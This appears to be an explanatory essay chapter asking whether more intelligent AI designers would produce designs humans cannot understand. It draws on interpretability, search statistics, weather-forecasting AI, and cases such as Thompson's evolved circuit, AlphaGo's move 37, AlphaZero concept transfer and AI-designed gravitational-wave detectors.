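A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which changes as it passes through the model. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers that correspond to familiar concepts, such as a direction associated with refusing a request. Pierucci and colleagues imagine another pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a program. A person might call this "violated expectation",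 but the pattern might represent something more precise.

They use a cardinality argument, one about the sizes of infinite sets, to show that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions:

1. A property of a model's internal states divides them into those that have it and those that don't. Each property is therefore a set of states.
2. If there are infinitely many possible states, the number of sets of states is uncountable, by a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor. This means that no list could include them all, even if the list were infinite.
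3. People describe things with finite strings of symbols, including mathematics and computer code. An infinite list could include every such string.

Conclusion: some properties of the model's states have no finite description.

The argument is valid, but it applies equally to an old-fashioned thermometer, if temperature is continuous. A superintelligence that communicated in finite messages couldn't describe all of the properties either, so the limit isn't specific to humans. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these properties are arbitrary divisions that a model never uses.

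A real model also stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has a finite number of states. If there are *N* states, there are 2ᴺ properties, and people could describe any of them by listing the states that have it. The difficulty is that most of these descriptions would be long. Even ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows only about 10¹⁴⁸ messages of 100 characters, so almost none of the properties could have a description that short.

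Any distinction a real model computes must have a finite description, because the model's parameters and code provide one. The cardinality argument therefore can't show that a model uses anything indescribable. But some of these descriptions may still be too long for a person to understand, or may rely on concepts a person can't grasp.

Pierucci and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and to investigate it they separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation if they can locate it in the model, detect when it is active and change it with predictable effects. They have interpreted it if they can say in human terms what it represents. For example, they might find that strengthening a pattern always changes how a model plans, while random changes of the same size do not, but still be unable to say what the pattern represents.

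A candidate xeno-representation would have to appear reliably in different contexts, changing it would have to affect what the model did, and attempts to say what it meant would have to give weak or inconsistent answers. Pierucci and colleagues stress the causal test because a pattern can correlate with something in the text but have little effect on the model's output.

They think nobody has reported such a thing because researchers mostly look for concepts they already have. For example, researchers often train a small program to detect a property such as sentiment or truthfulness, and people must first label examples of that property. The criticism is fair, and it means the familiar concepts found in models are not a representative sample. But a biased search isn't evidence that researchers have missed anything. Language models learn mainly from human writing, and Pierucci and colleagues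 expect much of what the models represent to overlap with human concepts.

In experiments, AI agents trained to cooperate can develop codes that work almost perfectly but that people find hard to interpret. Agents that start with human language can drift away from it if their training rewards only success at the task. But a code that is hard to interpret may still express familiar ideas, such as "enemy to the north."

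Pierucci and colleagues made up the xeno-representations in their catalog and don't report finding one in any model. One example is the "echoid", a pattern that makes widely separated words more likely to share some feature of spelling. People could describe the echoid completely once they had found it.

Even a real candidate might turn out to be something humans don't understand yet. People keep developing new concepts. Nobody had the modern concept of entropy in 1800, but physics students now learn it in a few weeks. A pattern that fits no existing human concept might therefore lead researchers to invent a new one. Pierucci and colleagues hope for this, and propose that researchers first locate and measure unfamiliar representations, then try to translate them at least in part. In the meantime, researchers could monitor when such a pattern was active and what it did, even if nobody knew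 what it meant.

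## How much better are the designs of a more intelligent designer?

Premise 4 of the inference is that a wide cognitive gap leads to a wide design gap. The size of the design gap depends on the task, since tic-tac-toe leaves no room for improvement and mathematics leaves a great deal. It helps to think of design as a search.

### Design as a search

A designer thinks of possible designs, judges them, and tries to improve the most promising ones. An engineer who wants a lighter bridge might sketch ten designs, calculate how much each could carry, and refine the best two.

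Greater intelligence can help at every stage of design. A better engineer starts with better sketches, because they use theory and experience to rule out most bad ideas before drawing them. They also judge the sketches more accurately, so they waste less time on bridges that would fail.

The largest gains often come from representing the problem differently. Suppose a lock has ten dials with ten digits each. Trying all ten billion combinations at one per second would take about 317 years. But someone who notices that each dial clicks faintly at the right digit can solve the dials separately, in at most 100 tries.

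Speed and numbers can replace this kind of insight when checking a candidate is easy and reliable. A computer that tried a billion combinations a second would open the lock within ten seconds without using the clicks. But if the lock had 20 dials, the computer might need more than 3,000 years, while the person listening for clicks would need at most 200 tries.

Good ideas also save more work where useful candidates are rare. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) counts the combinations of components that let people make more things once available as ready-made parts. Among drugs, 1,381 of 3,130 combinations did this. Among cooking ingredients, only 9,839 of about 65 million did, or one in 6,600. Picking combinations at random would therefore waste far more effort with ingredients than with drugs.

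### Keeping the best of a billion

The crudest way to search for a good design is to make N designs at random and keep the best. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes adult height, and that the designer always recognizes the best design. Gwern, a writer on statistics, notes that the expected quality of the best design has no exact formula, but for large N it is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes* (Ma and Tian, 2025) gives a correction that lowers this slightly. The expected best is about 3.2 standard deviations above average for a thousand designs, 4.9 for a million and 6.1 for a billion.

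The gains slow down because very good designs quickly become rare. About one design in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average, one in 32,000 is more than four, one in 3.5 million is more than five, and one in a billion is more than six. Getting from three standard deviations to four takes 43 times as many tries, and getting from five to six takes 290 times as many.

Better candidates can therefore replace a lot of extra searching. Suppose a second designer's average design is two standard deviations better than the first's, with the same spread. The best of a thousand designs by the second designer will be about 5.2 standard deviations above the first designer's average. The first designer would have to make about seven million designs to match it.

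A long search can achieve little if the designer judges quality poorly. If a test has a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the design that scores highest will on average be only half as far above the mean in quality as in score, measured in standard deviations. Choosing from a billion designs with this test gives an expected quality of 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, which is less than a perfect judge would get from a thousand designs.

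Designers usually build on earlier designs, so these figures understate what a search can do. Suppose someone makes 100 designs, keeps the best, makes 100 variations on it, and continues this way for ten rounds in total. The best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the variations in each round had the same spread around the previous winner, the final design would be about 25 standard deviations above the original average after 1,000 tries. Improvements usually get harder to find, so real designers would gain less. Cumulative culture works similarly.

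### When a few designs are worth more than all the others

Searching longer improves the best design found much more if the distribution of design values has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely good designs are rare but much less rare than on a bell curve. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a design's value exceeds *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α, where α is a constant. If α is 2, a design twice as valuable as another is only four times as rare, however valuable the other is.

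The table compares the two cases. The normal distribution in it has a standard deviation of 10% of the average.

| Designs tried | Expected best, normal | Expected best, Pareto with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 1.3 times the average | 28 times the average |
| A million | 1.5 times | 890 times |
| A billion | 1.6 times | 28,000 times |

On the Pareto distribution, searching a thousand times longer multiplies the value of the best design by about 32. A smaller α makes the tail heavier. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) gives an α of about 2/3 for the financial value of new drugs. With a tail that heavy, a thousand times as many tries would typically multiply the best result by about 32,000. Such a distribution has no finite average, because rare, enormous successes keep pulling the sample average up as the sample grows. *Economic returns of research* suggests that the idea of a "typical"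 discovery may then be meaningless.

No real distribution can continue like this forever, since no drug can be worth more than the whole economy. The estimate for drugs also comes from data sorted into only ten groups. Financial value also differs from quality, because if most doctors prescribe whichever drug is slightly better, a small difference in quality can produce a huge difference in sales. So a heavy tail in value is a reason to expect large rewards for finding the best design, but it doesn't show that the best design is very different from the second best, or harder to understand.

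### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and what else limits progress when intelligence is plentiful. He was applying a point from economics, that an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. The limits he listed include the slow pace of the physical world, missing data, chaotic systems, laws and social habits, and the laws of physics.

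For some tasks, people already know the best possible solution. To find a number between one and a million, a player can ask 20 yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the range. Nobody could guarantee success with 19, because 19 answers can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities.

Physical laws can also limit a particular kind of design. A power station that makes steam at 600°C and cools it to 30°C can turn at most about 65% of the heat into work. If an existing station manages 45%, even a perfect designer could get less than one and a half times as much work from the same heat. But a more intelligent designer might not use steam. Fuel cells produce electricity without burning the fuel, so this limit doesn't apply to them, although they have others. Similarly, Amodei expects most of the limits on his list to hold AI back at first, and expects AI to then find ways around many of them,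 though never around the laws of physics.

Waiting for experiments can matter more than any of these. If one year of a ten-year project is unavoidable waiting and the rest is thinking, infinitely fast thinking would make the project ten times faster. If five years are waiting, it would only double the speed. Amodei guesses that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is very skeptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments have to come after others.

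His case for a tenfold gain relies on a small number of major discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one a year, such as a new way to edit genes, and that these arguably account for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks they depend on talent because the same few people often make several, and because many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes in general.

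Neither observation is conclusive. Scientists who have made one discovery get more money and better colleagues, which would help them make another even if they were no more talented than others. Some of the 25 years may have gone into learning things that the method depended on. But the delay suggests that people can have most of the necessary facts for a long time without connecting them, and more intelligence should help them do that sooner.

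### AI scientists in invented worlds

In June 2026 the British research funding agency ARIA published a test that removed most of the waiting. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five laws unlike those on Earth, so an AI system could not recall them from its training. The system had three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to design experiments and work out the laws.

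OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry laws, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every causal law, and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five laws. Even these scores are generous, because ARIA counted the best of three attempts and did not penalize wrong laws.

The systems probably failed because they didn't think of the right experiments or hypotheses, so a more intelligent system could have done better. A lack of data is an unlikely explanation, since the systems could choose what to measure and the worlds were fully observable. ARIA also found that scores had risen a lot over the previous six months.

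In a second test, the systems had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material while paying for every experiment. ARIA let some of them write their own search programs or keep notes on strategy from earlier attempts. It was surprised that these additions brought little automatic benefit, and some systems spent much of their time fixing their programs.

### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that this tightly limits some predictions, however intelligent the forecaster. If errors double every two days, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more accurately extends useful forecasts by only about 20 days. Weather may be even harder to predict, because its smallest errors grow fastest. Each improvement in measurement would then add less time than the one before, and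 no improvement could extend the forecast past a fixed limit, which meteorologists have long put at about two weeks.

AI has improved forecasts a great deal within the limit. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its WeatherNext model can give an extra day of warning. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company's AI was, for a second season, predicting hurricane tracks better than the official US forecasts.

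The AI models needed about 40 years of records to forecast the weather, far less than experts had expected. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the models do well partly because their training data leaves so much out. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than one trained on everything. It had apparently learned how the fast variables affect the slow ones without reproducing the fast variables' rapidly growing errors. Pangu-Weather, a real weather model, showed the same pattern. The version that moves forward a day at a time made useful forecasts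 for 9.3 days, while the version that moves an hour at a time did so for only 2.0.

The same omission leaves the models without a proper butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances quickly grow into large ones. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports this fault in four recent models. The fault complicates the one result that seems to break the two-week limit, from Vonich and Hakim's *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025). They adjusted the starting conditions of the AI model GraphCast until its forecasts matched what had happened in 2020, and the adjusted forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

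Nobody could have made those adjustments to the starting conditions beforehand, because they depended on knowing how the weather turned out. The adjustments cut GraphCast's error at ten days by 86%, but when Vonich and Hakim put the same adjusted conditions into Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%. Much of the gain therefore came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. The result is a reason to doubt that the limit on weather forecasting is exactly two weeks, but forecasters still can't predict the weather a month ahead.

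Even a firm limit on prediction may not limit design much. In *superintelligence is not omniscience*, the LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, a commenter points out that a good planner would choose plans that don't require predicting unpredictable events. An architect can design a roof that survives next year's storms without knowing when they will come. Chaos matters more when a design has to control a chaotic system precisely, as a plan to manipulate one person for years might. Heninger and Johnson suspect that some human behavior is unpredictable in this way.

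### How much can a mind learn from a falling apple?

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* is about how much a sufficiently intelligent mind could infer from very little data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a code, at one bit a second. About four million bits arrive in a month and a half, then the signal stops for ten years. People work out that the message shows a world with five dimensions, and eventually they learn its physics. The senders are slow, rather stupid beings who are running Earth as a simulation, and people trick them into building nanomachines.

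Yudkowsky argues that people greatly underestimate how much information their senses give them. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

He accepts that, in theory, one bit can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, as in the number-guessing game. But this limit still allows a lot to be inferred from little data. If a theory of physics fits into 1,000 characters, then about 8,000 perfectly chosen bits would be enough to pick it out from every other theory of that length, and a single webcam picture contains millions of bits.

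titotal, who is a computational physicist, replies that hardly any of those bits would be about gravity. Once a few frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the next thousand add almost nothing. Newton's theory is that all masses attract each other, but two apples half a meter apart attract each other so weakly that a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. A video would show them falling side by side, which looks like evidence against the theory. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment with a 160 kg ball and a cage to keep out drafts.

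Many other theories would also fit the video. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. titotal illustrates the problem with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both came from graphics programs that contained neither Newton's laws nor Einstein's.

Part of this disagreement is about what Yudkowsky claimed. titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would consider general relativity fairly likely. If Yudkowsky meant only that it would think of the theory, his claim is easier to defend, because inventing a theory takes less data than confirming it. The spaceship example even supports this weaker claim, since Einstein developed general relativity from the observation that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from steady acceleration.

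But a designer usually needs to know which theory is true. Yudkowsky's own story supports titotal on this point. After ten years of work on the first message, the best minds on Earth still have two rival theories, and the first 128 bits of the second message discredit one of them. Later, people learn much of the aliens' science by reading about experiments the aliens have already done.

Weather forecasting supports both sides. The estimate of 10³⁰ years was a bad guess about how much data a learner would need, which is the kind of mistake Yudkowsky describes. But better data helps even the best models. *WeatherNext 3* reports that a model also trained on weather station readings made significantly smaller errors in local forecasts of temperature and humidity.

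### A better design can be easier to understand

A more intelligent designer might make much better designs that people can still understand. The argument that greater intelligence leads to incomprehensible designs needs two steps, one from greater intelligence to better designs and another from better designs to incomprehensible ones. People often treat these as a single step.

A cleverer solution can be better and still easy to understand, as a chessboard puzzle shows. Someone cuts off two opposite corners of the board, leaving 62 squares, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover it if each covers two neighboring squares. One solver could try arrangement after arrangement, but a cleverer one notices that the missing corners are the same color, so 32 squares of one color remain and only 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each color, so the task is impossible. This solution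 is better than trying arrangements because it is much shorter and also works for a board with a million squares, yet a child can follow it.

In engineering, a better design is sometimes simpler. An electric motor wastes much less energy than a gasoline engine and has far fewer moving parts. But designers tend to use up the simple improvements first, and may then have to add complicated ones to get a little more performance. Better designs could therefore become harder to understand on average, even though a design doesn't have to be harder to understand to be better.

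ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026) reports that WeatherNext divides the world into squares 28 km wide, about 100 times coarser than traditional high-resolution models, and that researchers only partly understand why it does so well. A trained network is harder to understand than a traditional model because it is a mass of numbers rather than equations a meteorologist can read. But the model is at most not yet understood, and if Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right about coarse data, they have explained a good part of its success in terms that people can follow.

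A design can also be hard to understand without coming from an intelligent designer. Natural selection is a search in which random mutation produces the candidates, and those that survive and reproduce better tend to spread. It works without foresight or any understanding of the problem, but it has tested enormous numbers of candidates over billions of years. As a liter of bacteria grows to a trillion cells, each possible single-letter change to their DNA typically occurs dozens of times.

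Natural selection made the human body, which biologists still find very hard to explain. Amodei observes that anyone who has seen a diagram of human metabolism knows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one part. Engineers usually keep the parts of a machine separate so that they can test and repair them. Natural selection doesn't favor bodies that are easy to understand, so one molecule may do several unrelated jobs. Computer programs that imitate evolution have also produced puzzling electronic circuits.

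A superintelligence that tested its designs only for performance might produce the same kind of tangle, but so might a fast program that didn't understand what it was making. Developers could also reward an AI for designs that people can explain. Those designs might perform somewhat worse, but a more intelligent designer would probably be better at keeping the loss small.

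## Which machine-made designs have people been unable to explain?

Engineers have used automatic search to design things since at least the 1990s, and some of the results have baffled the people who ran the search. The best-documented cases show how long the confusion lasted and what caused it.

### A circuit that needed cells it wasn't connected to

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a program that imitates natural selection to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He used 100 cells of a chip that a computer can rewire. A string of 1,800 binary digits determined what each cell did and how it was connected to its neighbors.

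The program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played both tones and measured how differently the circuit responded to them. It then kept the best string and made 49 new strings by combining and randomly altering the better ones. After about 4,100 generations, the output switched cleanly between zero and five volts. The experiment took two to three weeks.

Many people had thought the task impossible. The circuit had no clock, and each cell reacts in under five billionths of a second, while the slower tone repeats once every thousandth of a second. Thompson held cells at constant values to see which mattered. The circuit used only 32 cells, and some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. He suspected they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic effects on their neighbors. The circuit was also sensitive to temperature, and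 its score fell by about 7% when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

Engineers who later analyzed the circuit were also puzzled by how it times input pulses. Whenever the input voltage goes high, the circuit settles into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second and stays there until the input drops. Almost immediately after the drop, the output correctly indicates how long the pulse lasted, although the engineers could not detect any activity during the pulse that could have timed it.

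They worked out most of the rest. The pulse leaves behind a small difference that depends on its length, and they could explain and simulate how the circuit turns that difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie along the path of signals whose timing is critical, and slightly change their delay. But the engineers never found what stores the length of the pulse. They guessed that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip, but neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. The manufacturer soon stopped making that kind of chip, which probably made further investigation harder.

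Even this partial explanation let the engineers conclude that the circuit was very unlikely to fail suddenly after working well for a long time, because every pulse returns it to the same fixed state.

Nobody foresaw Thompson's circuit, and nobody yet understands one part of it. The explanation lacks a physical detail of a particular chip, and finding that detail probably requires better measurements rather than greater intelligence.

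According to Thompson, the design is strange because his program did not need to divide the circuit into parts and restrict how they interact, as human engineers must do to design one on paper. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* compares this kind of search to tinkering. Its title refers to a circuit that was supposed to generate a regular signal by itself but instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers.

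### An antenna like a bent paper clip

In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, called ST5, with antennas that engineers had evolved in simulation. Each antenna looks like a bent paper clip. In tests of an early version, a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a conventional pair. When NASA changed the satellites' planned orbit, the engineers evolved a new antenna within about a month.

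No engineer would have drawn the antenna's shape, but the physics is familiar. The program scored each candidate by solving the equations of electromagnetism, and an engineer can use the same equations to calculate the effect of bending one segment differently. But the engineer needs a computer to do this and can't give a short reason for each bend. The details of the design are not yet understood, and NASA, which needed an antenna that worked, had little reason to pay anyone to explain them.

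The electrical engineer Kaushik Sengupta and his colleagues at Princeton University applied a similar approach to radio chips in work published in December 2024. Engineers usually build the metal structures on these chips from familiar shapes, such as lines and coils, whose behavior they can estimate. In "inverse design", engineers specify the behavior and let a program search for the shape. Sengupta's team divided the area into tiny squares, each either metal or empty. They trained a neural network to predict how any pattern of squares would handle radio signals, so a search program could try huge numbers of patterns within minutes. Even a 20-by-20 grid allows 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10¹²⁰.

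The resulting patterns look random. Sengupta said people could not really understand them, although the designs could work better than conventional ones. He also said human designers still had to correct the software's mistakes.

If he meant that nobody has a short explanation of the patterns, they are not yet understood. These chips are a better candidate than the antenna for a design beyond human comprehension, because the current in each square depends on the squares around it, so a team can't divide up the squares as specialists divide up an airliner. But the search did not select for patterns that people could follow, so the lack of an obvious explanation is not good evidence that none exists. An engineer who removed every square that made no difference might find a familiar shape in what remained.

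### Move 37

AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol was move 37 of their second game, in 2016. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks trained first on human games and then on games it played against itself. It estimated that a human would play the move about one time in ten thousand, but its search rated the move highly, and AlphaGo won the game.

AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Experts thought this was a mistake because players had learned that such a move gives the opponent too much territory along the side. In this game, the stone's influence over the center was worth more than that territory. Professionals can now explain the trade and have played similar moves themselves.

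*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) cites move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only machines have. That was a fair description on the day of the game, but it turned out that people had only failed to foresee the move and could explain it afterward.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

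Go players had to work out the idea behind move 37 for themselves. Schut and colleagues tested whether researchers could extract ideas from a superhuman program and teach them to people. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Any idea that explained the disagreement was probably one that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
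2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers, *z*. They looked for a list of weights, *v*, mostly zeros, for which the weighted sum *v·z* was at least as high at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the worse ones. They called each such *v* a concept.
3. They tried to teach the concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which initially agreed with the finished version less than 20% of the time on positions that fit the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
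4. They kept a concept only if it was easier to reconstruct from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This eliminated another 27.1% of what remained.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed screening. Schut and colleagues tested 13 concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied the lines AlphaZero would have played, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words or told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together.

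| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 25% of the puzzles to solving 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because results this mixed imply a value of at least 0.3. Even then, a gain this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

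The cause of the gain is less clear. Schut and colleagues also trained the earlier version of AlphaZero on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, and it learned much less from those. They ran no such comparison with people. The grandmasters may have improved partly because they had realized that the answers would be strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for unusual ideas anyway. Grandmasters also got credit for choosing AlphaZero's move whether or not they knew why it was good.

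Schut and colleagues tested people only on concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples, so the scores can't show whether people could learn the concepts they rejected. Many of those may not have been worth learning, since some applied to only one position.

One chess puzzle shows what an explanation can look like. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first put the bishop where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later, White gave up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That trade normally loses, but here White was better because the pawn's advance had exposed Black's king. If the pawn had not moved, White would have been losing. Anyone who knows this understands the plan by the standard engineers apply to bridges.

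The concept behind the puzzle is harder to explain. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't immediately clear what this puzzle has in common with another based on the same concept. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, so people may have begun to use an idea that nobody can state.

AlphaZero's ideas overlap with human ones, which probably helps people learn them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in its network, although it was trained without human games. People may find it easier to learn a new combination of such concepts than something unrelated to what they know.

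### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes. The LIGO observatory detects them by sending laser light down two perpendicular 4 km arms and comparing the light that comes back. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* estimates that people have explored about ten fundamentally different layouts for such detectors in 60 years, while a grid of standard parts allows roughly 10³⁰ configurations.

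In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched this space with a program called Urania. They began with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable numbers. Making a mirror perfectly transparent effectively removes it, so the program could try new layouts by adjusting the numbers. It ran a thousand searches in parallel and scored each design mainly on its simulated sensitivity. The work took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

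They found 50 designs more sensitive than Voyager, a proposed successor to LIGO's current detectors. They had already tuned Voyager's settings for each task, so the new designs must have had better layouts as well as better settings. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. It could detect events 4.1 times as far away, so it would cover about 69 times the volume of space and might detect 69 times as many.

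These gains exist only in simulation, and a simulation can be incomplete. When Krenn and colleagues checked sensitivity at too few frequencies, the program produced designs with narrow peaks at exactly those frequencies. They also found that heat would cause unacceptable noise in some of the simplified designs, and had to adjust them.

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, the physicist Rana Adhikari said the program's first designs were "really not comprehensible by people". The article reports that the team cleaned up the designs but needed months to work out what one of them was doing. That design sent the light around an extra 3 km ring before measuring it. Russian physicists had identified the underlying principles decades earlier as a way to reduce quantum noise, but nobody had tried them in an experiment.

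Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs in some detail. In the supernova detector, light pushes on 10-gram mirrors, and their movement amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. The team checked this by simulating mirrors too heavy to move. In a general-purpose design, a little light leaks back from a filter into the main detector. Blocking the leak would make the detector 1.4 times less sensitive at one low frequency. In both cases, the team predicts what changing part of the design would do and explains why.

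Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, give a gloomier account of the same project. They write that half a year of analysis did not reveal the "underlying big picture". The team could calculate what the detectors would do but could not say why they worked. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the physicists identified the mechanisms in a few designs but perhaps found no general principle that would have led them to these or similar designs.

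The explanations also cover simplified versions. For the neutron-star design, the least intuitive of the three, the team accepted half the sensitivity to get a simpler layout. People may understand the simpler detector without understanding the best one. Three of the 50 designs are now largely understood in their simplified form, and most of the others are probably not yet understood.

Krenn and Champion compare the situation to a Ted Chiang short story in which humans have given up original research and spend their time interpreting the science of genetically enhanced "metahumans". They believe the world is close to this point. The detectors are weak evidence for that, because Urania is a numerical search program, and the people who struggled to explain its results know much more physics than was programmed into it. Its advantage was that it could test a huge number of layouts that no physicist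 would have bothered to try.

### Searching for designs that people can read

Krenn has also used computers to design tabletop experiments with light since his time at the University of Vienna. Scientific American's *Physicists Unleash AI to Devise Unthinkable Experiments* describes an early program that he and his colleagues wrote to find experiments they would not have thought of themselves. One of the group's computer-made designs led in 2017 to a new way of entangling photons, or linking them so that they share a single quantum state. Krenn and Champion say that working out the physics behind such a design usually took weeks.

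The group then began asking the computer for designs that people could understand. It drew on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds, roughly, that scientists understand something when they can see what a theory implies without exact calculation. In 2021 the group introduced Theseus, a program that represents an experiment as a graph (dots joined by lines) and removes whatever the experiment doesn't need. Krenn and Champion report that people can usually understand the results immediately. After seeing how one solution entangled two-state quantum systems, they could extend it to systems with more states without searching again.

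Some machine-made designs surprise people but can still be understood. Quanta Magazine reports that one of Krenn's students used the group's software to look for a better way to do entanglement swapping, which entangles two particles that have never met. The result looked nothing like the standard design from 1993, and Krenn was convinced that it was wrong. But it used ideas from another area of optics and was simpler than the human design. A mathematical analysis confirmed that it should work, and in 2024 a team in China built it and showed that it did.

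AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, likewise produces code that engineers can inspect line by line. But people can read a result without understanding it. Quanta Magazine reports that the physicist Kyle Cranmer and his collaborators used machine learning to find a short formula for the density of clumps of dark matter. It fits the data better than a formula that people had devised, but Cranmer says it lacks "the story about how you get there". Any physicist can use the formula and calculate what happens when one of its terms changes, but nobody has yet explained it by deriving it from known physics.

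AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, work that earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its predictions come from a large neural network rather than a formula, so they don't give biologists a theory of how proteins fold. Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment, and argue that scientists would still want to know how it reached its answers.

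### What made the designs hard to explain

Go players came to understand AlphaGo's move, but nobody has completely explained Thompson's circuit, which came from random mutation. If designs became harder to understand mainly because their designers were more intelligent, the move should have been harder to explain than the circuit. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Go has simple rules and everything relevant is visible on the board, while a chip has physical properties that engineers can't easily measure. But it does show that an unexplained design is poor evidence of an intelligent designer.

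The way people set up the search seems to have mattered more. The programs that produced the circuit, the antenna, the radio chips and the first detector layouts were all rewarded for performance but not for making designs easy to follow. They also searched in unusual places. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, a talk on further work of this kind, Klimesch says AI-based methods have different biases from human experts. Krenn's experiments with light come closest to testing whether the setup mattered. Before the group began searching for simple graphs, people needed weeks to understand results, and afterward they understood them at once. Some of that improvement may have come from experience or from easier problems.

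For the neutron-star detector, a more readable design was half as sensitive, and a company competing on performance might not accept that loss. Krenn and Champion suggest leaving the search unchanged and building a separate "Teacher AI" to explain the results, with diagrams, worked examples and exercises to test whether people had understood. They had seen no practical effort to build one for science. If it worked, it would help only with designs that have an explanation people can follow.

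In other cases, nobody has tried very hard to explain the design. Search programs can also produce designs faster than people can explain them. If one team needed three months to explain each of the 50 detectors, it would take more than 12 years to explain them all, and Urania could have found many more by then. Most machine-made designs could therefore remain unexplained even if people could understand every one of them.

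None of these designs is clearly incomprehensible in practice, and there is no positive reason to think any of them is incomprehensible in principle. This is only weak evidence that incomprehensible designs don't exist, partly because engineers may discard designs that make no sense to them before anyone else hears of them. Adhikari said that if his students had brought him one of the detector designs, he would have told them it was ridiculous.

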